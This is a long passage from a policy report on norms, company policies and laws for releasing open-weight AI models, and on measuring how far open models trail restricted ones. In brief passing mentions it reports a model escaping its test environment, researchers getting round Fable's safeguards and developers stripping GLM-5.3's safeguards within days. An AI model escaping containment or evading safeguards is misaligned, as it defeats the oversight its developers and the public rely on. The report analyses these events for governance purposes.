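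On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two of the Stanford essay's four authors, circulated a statement condemning the deployment. Hundreds of people signed it, including employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledged that the field still lacked norms for developing and deploying such models, but said it should still condemn clearly irresponsible conduct.

Dustin Tran of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, opposed Kilcher's unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan. But he also thought a letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and wanted a more civil approach, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

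The episode is good evidence that many researchers were willing to censure a colleague in public, but weaker evidence of a norm on release. The signatories objected above all to bots that deceived people and spread hatred, and they accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech. They were enforcing an older and more widely shared norm against deceiving people. If Kilcher had published the same weights without running the bots, fewer people would probably have signed a letter.

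The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'* recounts a more ambitious precedent that Reich drew from CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna organised a network of scientists who agreed not to experiment on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish work that broke the rule, and scientific bodies promised to exclude offenders from conferences. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke the rule by producing gene-edited babies, and he lost his job and went to prison.

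A prison sentence is a legal sanction, so the case is weak evidence of what the journals and conferences could have achieved by themselves. Their sanctions also work only on people who want to publish or attend. Kilcher had his own audience, which mostly liked the video, and within days it was the fifth most viewed on his channel.

### Proposals for tiers and zones

Three years later, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) still found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to publish the weights of an advanced model. They contrasted Anthropic, which had warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone build chemical or biological weapons, with DeepSeek, whose open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. They acknowledged that such benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic had warned about. Even so, one company could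 treat a model as too dangerous to publish while another published the weights of a model with similar ability.

One proposal is to open models in proportion to their demonstrated safety, with government safety institutes setting the thresholds. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with suitable credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could work with the model in a closed computing environment.

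Toh and Jain propose three tiers based on what people want a model for. Models for learning would be open to everyone, but developers would deliberately limit what these models can do. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, and nobody would publish their weights. A regulator would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these ratings, so a developer could not get a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

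If regulators ran the scheme, it would be closer to law than to a norm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from China, relies more on developers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, with staff of Z.ai. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

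Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. They also want developers to judge a model by what a skilled team could get it to do after altering the weights. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. One that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well behind needs only light checks. The rule works only if someone can measure the gap between open and closed models with reasonable accuracy.

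The framework is more credible because Z.ai, which publishes near-frontier weights, helped write it. It also presents the release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, since vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights. But a model belongs in the green zone only if the risk remains acceptable after someone has removed its safeguards. Outside developers removed GLM-5.3's safeguards within days, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the altered model was dangerous. The framework appeared after that release, so the first real test of Z.ai's commitment will be a later model that attracts customers but falls in the yellow zone.

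### Which practices already qualify

The informal size limit that other developers observed during the GPT-2 release probably came closest to Bicchieri's definition of a norm. Consistent with that definition, their restraint depended on what others did and ended once the two students showed that not everyone was conforming.

Testing for dangerous abilities before release is a stronger candidate for a norm today. In 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests, which Özcan and colleagues saw as a sign of "a growing norm". They also criticised Meta for publishing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, so there is at least some expectation that developers should test and report. It is less clear whether developers' preference for testing is conditional, since some might test in any case, to avoid embarrassment or satisfy a government.

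A newer candidate norm is giving defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic did so in April 2026, Z.ai in August and OpenAI in September. The list is short, but it includes competitors in two countries, and Z.ai and OpenAI acted after Anthropic had set a prominent example. There is no evidence that others would object if the next developer skipped this step. The head start also varies from days to months, so developers have not settled what the rule requires.

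Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, but this does not count as a community norm. It protects their income, so they would have reason to do it whatever others thought.

The oldest norm in the field favours openness. Liang and colleagues describe transparency and openness as long-standing values in AI research, and the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights drew on them. Bicchieri observes that when several norms could apply, people tend to follow the one that fits how they classify the situation. Someone who sees a model as software will feel some obligation to share it, while someone who sees it as a hazardous material will feel obliged to contain it. Part of the dispute over release is therefore about which comparison is right, and better tests of what a model can do should help to settle that question.

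### Incumbents, outsiders and sanctions

Large companies can meet a norm that requires extensive testing more easily than small ones. They also have the staff to sit on boards and draft guidance, so they are likely to shape the rules. Scaling the requirements to capability, as Tse and colleagues do, would spare most small developers. But a startup that caught up with the frontier on a modest budget would face the heaviest requirements just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Testing by public institutes would ease this burden. The American and British institutes have already tested Kimi K3, so a developer need not pay for every evaluation itself.

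The objection that a norm can't bind people who reject it is harder to answer. Seger and colleagues describe how Google withheld the code for DreamBooth, a technique for imitating a subject or style in generated images, because of the risk of misuse. One person reproduced it in 11 days and published the result. Bicchieri's definition allows for some deviance, and most norms survive it, but a norm on release leaves less room for deviance because one publication can undo everyone else's restraint.

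A norm can help even if some developers don't follow it. If eight of the ten developers in the earlier example agreed never to release without the group's consent, and the group judged correctly, the risk of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to 19%, because only the other two could make one. This estimate is optimistic, since developers who refuse to join are probably more inclined than average to think their models safe. Restraint by most developers can also delay a release even if it does not prevent it.

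Developers can also evade a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. A company that uses a powerful model internally and never announces it similarly avoids expectations about release.

Norms do not always need sanctions, since some people conform because they consider others' expectations legitimate. But people may conform too little if they underestimate others' willingness to do the same. In a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Developers might likewise underestimate how many of their rivals would wait if others did, and a public commitment from each would be an easy way to correct the mistake.

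When money is at stake, though, wanting the good opinion of peers is unlikely to be enough to make developers follow a norm. The strongest informal sanction so far came from Hugging Face, which, unlike a model's critics, could remove the model. Tse and colleagues also regard hosting platforms as the natural place to control access once a developer has given up control. But Hugging Face acted against GPT-4chan after it had been downloaded more than 1,400 times. For a model as capable as GLM-5.3, that would be too late, so a platform would have to examine the model before accepting its files.

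## Company policies and government rules as alternatives to community norms

A hosting site can refuse a file, but it can't make a developer test a model before uploading it. A developer can commit to such tests in a written policy, and a government can require them by law. Within about seven months in 2026, a leading company rewrote its policy, the US government forced two models offline, and the president signed a voluntary agreement with the industry.

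### A company's own rules

In a safety framework, a developer specifies in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model would need. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

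Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because of the weapons risk it had warned about, Anthropic filtered weapons-related requests and guarded the model's weights more strictly.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework and said that, after more than two years' experience, it wanted to strengthen what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

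Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry and sets out the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports separately. The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have moved to an appendix, and another appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

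A promise to pause doesn't disadvantage a company until one of its models reaches the threshold. After that, pausing puts the company at a greater disadvantage with every advance by a rival, and the company is free to amend the promise. Anthropic amended its promise openly, with a version number and a changelog, so outsiders could compare the texts and object, but they could not stop the change.

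Companies sometimes restrain themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that OpenAI also halted training and testing of its most advanced models in September, after one escaped its test environment. In all three cases, managers' judgement at the time seems to have mattered more than the wording of a framework, and new managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could judge differently.

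### The June order and the recall of Fable

In an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The public could wait much longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first. The order adds that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

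Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived three days after Fable 5 went on sale and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

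The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Publishers of open weights also use this argument from marginal risk. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the argument in an open letter. A senior official told Politico anonymously that the government had acted as "a last resort" after begging Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge the dispute on its merits.

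It did not consult widely inside government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council objects that officials negotiated these terms privately, which left the next company without guidance. It also considers export controls the wrong tool, because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but here they took a whole service away from a class of users.

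### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was next, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

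In early August, the administration finished the voluntary framework called for in the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting had agreed to it but that officials did not intend to publish it. Forlini (2026) adds that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), writing in the national security law publication Lawfare, asked which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

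Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, but concedes that no single step created one. The framework did not yet exist when the government acted on Fable and GPT-5.6, so neither company can have broken it. But each later developer knows that a refusal could bring another letter, which makes it hard to call participation voluntary. The arrangement also lacks the safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner does want Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

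### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.

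None of the four promises covers when to release a model or to whom. A company could keep all four and still publish the weights of a dangerous model, if its auditors had found the controls satisfactory during training.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't binding in any other way. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* notes that companies choose their own evaluators, may keep the findings private and face no stated penalty. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*) that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

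It could still have helped create a norm. Six rivals publicly announced that they would all do the same thing, which should have made each more confident that the others would. But that confidence can't last without evidence, and a signatory that never sees the others' audits can't tell whether it is the only one taking audits seriously.

### Weights that are already public

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on launch day, the letter three days later would have achieved almost nothing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The plausible ones are the chips that run large models and the companies that rent out those chips. American export rules generally exclude software that anyone can already obtain, so a government that wants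 to control the weights themselves has to act before publication.

In the United States, government rules on model weights could conflict with the Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include the protections speech would receive. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

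The June order does not mention open weights or foreign models. A Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer a model for a classified American test, and the government can download the weights anyway once they are public, as it did to test Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Defenders can learn what to expect from such tests, but the results come too late to influence the release.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a model on the EU market. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the others, so even the makers of a model as open as Apertus have to summarise their training data.

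The exemption covers only models whose licence lets people use, modify and redistribute them freely. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably does not qualify, because large hosting companies may sell it only after signing an agreement with Moonshot. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would exceed that threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model.

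Developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. These rules do not ban open release. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but existing copies of an open-weight model would remain in use.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules were not designed for a laboratory that posts model weights on an American website for users everywhere.

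Chinese policymakers have reasons to keep that route open. War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes businesses and governments towards Chinese ones, which helps Chinese firms win customers and influence technical standards. After the Fable shutdown, a foreign company had reason to prefer weights that Washington could not switch off. But an attacker can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese software as easily as against American, and a laboratory that publishes its best weights gives them to its competitors. As Chinese models approach the frontier, both concerns will probably matter more to Beijing.

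### Amodei's proposal

In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's own pause and outlined the law that the company would like. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) criticise the plan from the left and the right respectively, but describe its five principles in similar terms.

Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control dangers, and the government could block its training, internal use or sale. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access". Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. They would also have to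 meet set safety thresholds before advancing further.

Most release rules take effect when a developer offers a model to outsiders. Amodei's would apply months earlier, so they would also cover models that a company never sells. To block a model, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Anthropic had said was missing in June. A more cautious draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in September, would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft would override state laws without offering a strong federal standard in return.

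Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think even the November plan is too weak and want to outlaw superintelligent AI. David Sacks, the president's adviser, considers such plans unnecessary. In a September post, he told Amodei and Altman, who had both called for a slower pace, "You guys are the frontier," and argued that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Sacks warned that if they refused, they would expose their campaign as "another bid for regulatory capture".

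Either company could slow down tomorrow, as Sacks says, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run. But neither can count on the other to do the same, and Sacks also opposed relaxing antitrust law to let the two agree on a pace. A rule that applied to both would solve that problem. His view that their competitors "aren't even at the frontier" also looked weaker within days, when CAISI reported how close GLM-5.3 had come to the frontier in hacking.

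The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argues that only rich companies could afford to comply. Lawmakers can largely address this with thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, tries to do. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require continuous assessment by a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup would be far below both figures. But if the Commerce Department licensed only a few verifiers, a growing company could wait months for an appointment, and the shortage would protect incumbents even if nothing in the law favored them.

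The magazine also charges that the evaluators are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic also pays another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either evaluator has softened a finding, but a law that gave evaluators power over competitors would need strict rules about who pays and appoints them. The objection is stronger against the September accord, which lets every company pick its own evaluator.

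### Who decides, and who notices

The three kinds of rule differ most in what happens when someone breaks them or when the rule itself is wrong.

| | Community norm | Company policy | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members of the field, gradually | The company's managers and board | Legislators, then officials and courts |
| Who is bound | People who care what others in the field expect | One company | Everyone the law covers within its territory |
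| How people notice a breach | Peers see the release and object | Staff or reviewers find it, if they have access | Inspectors, auditors or mandatory incident reports reveal it |
| How people correct a mistake | Expectations change, often slowly | The company issues a new version | Courts hear appeals, or legislators amend the law |

The action against Fable combined features of company policy and law. It had the force of law, but the government could change its criteria as freely as a company changes a policy, and nobody outside the government could see them. Anthropic negotiated privately for 18 days and got what may have been a mistake corrected. A small developer with no lobbyists would have had a much harder time doing so.

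Law takes much of its content from company policies and community norms. Legislators rarely know which tests are useful or what safeguards are practical, so they borrow from companies that have tried some. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change it if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days, so a company can legally weaken its framework but cannot ignore it. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the biggest companies by having a verifier also judge whether the framework was good enough.

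Voluntary promises can acquire legal weight without a new statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises clients that commitments like the September accord can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. People harmed by a model could point out in a lawsuit that six competitors had promised outside audits and the defendant had skipped them. The court would then treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company does.

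A law can also strengthen a norm by assuring each developer that its rivals face the same requirements. A secret framework can't do this, because rivals can't see what it requires. Other laboratories could learn that the government had wanted something from GPT-5.6, but not what OpenAI had been told. Public rules also give researchers and journalists a standard for criticising releases, including those by companies the law doesn't cover.

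Government rules can't reach many of the people who matter to open-weight release. Congress can't require a Chinese laboratory to delay a model, and no regulator can keep track of every hobbyist who alters one and uploads it. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights even though Congress couldn't require it to. Whether the next laboratory does the same will depend partly on whether its customers and competitors expect it to.

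## Measuring the gap between open and restricted models

Some proposed rules, such as the framework Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai staff, depend on how far open-weight models trail the best restricted models (those without public weights). Stanford researchers measured this gap in 2022, and others have since measured it with different methods and got quite different results.

### The HELM comparison

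Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on HELM, a set of benchmarks they had first presented in November 2022. The team classed ten models as "open", meaning open-weight, and 17 as "limited-access", meaning available through an API. The other three were closed, and the team could test them only because the owners granted special access.

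Before HELM, developers had tested their models on different tasks, so their results were hard to compare. The average model had results for 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and HELM raised that share to 96%. A scenario is a task with a particular kind of text, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles or summarising news stories. All 16 are in English; nine involve answering questions, two involve finding relevant passages, and the rest involve summarising or classifying text.

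The team gave every model the same prompts, which typically contained five solved examples followed by the question. Because the choice of examples can change the score, the team ran the tests three times with different examples. In total, the tests cost $38,001 in API charges and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

To compare access levels, Liang and colleagues picked the most accurate open, limited-access and closed models for each scenario. Because these models could differ between scenarios, their chart also marks the score of the best overall model at each access level.

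Limited-access models generally ranked highest, followed by closed models and then open ones. The best open model was usually within 5 percentage points of the best model from the other two categories. The gap was larger in the two information retrieval scenarios and in the scenarios that require a lot of factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and the runner-up, from Anthropic, scored 36.2%, so every open model trailed text-davinci-002 by more than 25 points.

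The paper's summary sounds bleaker, describing "a consistent gap on all core scenarios" between open models and the rest. Both descriptions can be true, since a model that trails by three points on every scenario is consistently behind and fairly close. But someone who read only the summary would probably imagine a larger gap than most of the scores show.

### Other explanations for the ranking

Instruction tuning, which is further training to make a model follow instructions, seems to have helped a great deal in this ranking. Text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model were the only large models in the study that had it, and Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, came close to TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion. A developer can apply the same tuning to a model and then publish the weights, so the ranking does not show that keeping a model's weights private makes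 it more capable.

Below the top three models, access level predicts little about accuracy. Meta's OPT-175B, an open model, came fourth in head-to-head accuracy comparisons. Of the 15 limited-access text models, only text-davinci-002 ranked above it. The original GPT-3, which had the same number of parameters as OPT-175B, ranked lower.

Training resources differed too. TNLG v2 had three times as many parameters as the largest open model in the study, and Liang and colleagues note that models that took more resources to train generally did better.

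Giving every model the same prompts was fair in one sense, but it suited some models better than others. Google's T5 and BigScience's T0++, both open, were not built for prompts with five examples. The format of a question could also matter more than the choice of model. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when the team presented each ending separately and 30.2% when it listed the endings together as multiple-choice options. A 5-point difference between access categories is small compared with that 48.9-point difference.

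The study also left out several leading models, all of them closed, because the team could not get access to them. These included Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher. The closed category therefore contained only three models whose owners had agreed to the test, and two of those were different sizes of TNLG v2. Its second place is weak evidence about closed models in general, since adding PaLM alone might have moved the category to first. Liang and colleagues also warned that developers disclose some models late or not at all.

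In "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", Liang et al. presented the gap between open and restricted models as a snapshot. They thought the recent open models OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B had greatly narrowed it within a year. They hoped their findings would inform release norms, and they urged the field to keep tracking the gap because it affects who holds power over the technology.

### Points and months

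HELM measures the gap as a difference in accuracy at one moment. Later studies often measure it as the time since a restricted model first matched the best open-weight model's current score.

Suppose an open model scores 57 on some index and the best restricted model scores 62. The restricted model's developer first passed 57 three months earlier. The open model is then 5 points, or three months, behind. If the developer had taken ten months to get from 57 to 62, the gap would still be 5 points, but the lag would be ten months.

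This can make the same gap look small or large. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calculated that closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by 0.5 points that August. (Mozilla, like most of the sources below, calls every model without public weights "closed".) TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reports that in November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI put open models about a year behind. The two groups used different benchmarks, which may explain much of the difference. But both could be right, because a half-point gap is a long lag if restricted models have barely improved for a year.

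A lag of three months means that restricted models reached the level of today's best open model three months ago. An open model may take more or less than three months to match today's best restricted model, so neither measure is a forecast.

### Estimates since 2024

One of Epoch AI's examples in 2024 was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released about 16 months after the model it matched, OpenAI's first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI later built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it estimated that open models lagged restricted ones by an average of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at 4 months, or 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

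The latest general estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Raschka chose this index because it puts models from different years on a common scale, whereas the tests in the company's main index change between versions. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

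Claude Fable 5.2 led on that date with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 31 points behind at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, open models lagged restricted ones by only 64 days. Twenty-nine days later the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are, and an average over several months is fairer.

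Raschka estimates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind proprietary models at its release, whereas Epoch AI's comparison gives 16 months. Epoch AI counted from the first GPT-4, while Raschka counted from the first proprietary model on the chart to reach Llama's score. The 71 days start in May 2024, the first month the chart covers. The chart would not show an earlier model with the same score, so the real lag may have been longer.

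Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a straight line through open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not trust this result, and the same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. Raschka published the 93-day figure on 3 December 2026, the date projected for the gap to close.

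Mozilla has published figures that can be extrapolated in a similar way. It used data from METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's results from September 2026. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, though its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

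On general benchmarks, open-weight models were about a year behind in 2024 and about three to five months behind in late 2025 and 2026. Most of that improvement seems to have come early. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The score gap Mozilla reported also fell to nearly zero in early 2025, before widening to 3.3 points.

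### One model, two to eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Different tests have placed it anywhere from two to eight months behind the frontier. The shortest estimates come from DeepSeek's own report and from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the main Artificial Analysis index. The longest comes from CAISI (2026), the American government institute. Its British counterpart published two results for cybersecurity in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

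| Who compared | Tests | Similar restricted model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
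| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It treats each model like a student with an ability θ, and each task like an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

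On the scale CAISI reports, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. CAISI committed to its list in advance, so it could not pick tests that made DeepSeek V4 Pro look bad, and it included two non-public sets of tasks. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to rule out a mistake in its own setup. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most 3 points behind GPT-5.5, but both models were close to full marks, which leaves little room for a gap. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored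 78%.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern on a larger set of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public data and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers have trained on public questions, deliberately or by accident. That would make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier only if its developer had done this more than the developers of restricted models. Both open and closed models memorise material. When the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Pogorelec adds that the firm had seen closed models do this as well.

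CAISI's figure also needs some care because it compares American models with Chinese ones, not restricted models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons were nearly equivalent in April 2026, but an American open-weight model such as Ergo would count towards the American side. CAISI also has a political mandate. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's parent agency works to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, which is a reasonable answer to suspicions of bias, and the private benchmarks in the LessWrong post give a similar lag.

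The estimates also differ for other models. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and reports a lag of 3.4 months.

### Differences between fields

In 2022 the open models in HELM did worst on questions that required factual knowledge. By 2026 Mozilla considered open models at or near parity with closed models in general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Closed models still led in reasoning, in finding information in very long texts, and in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with software tools.

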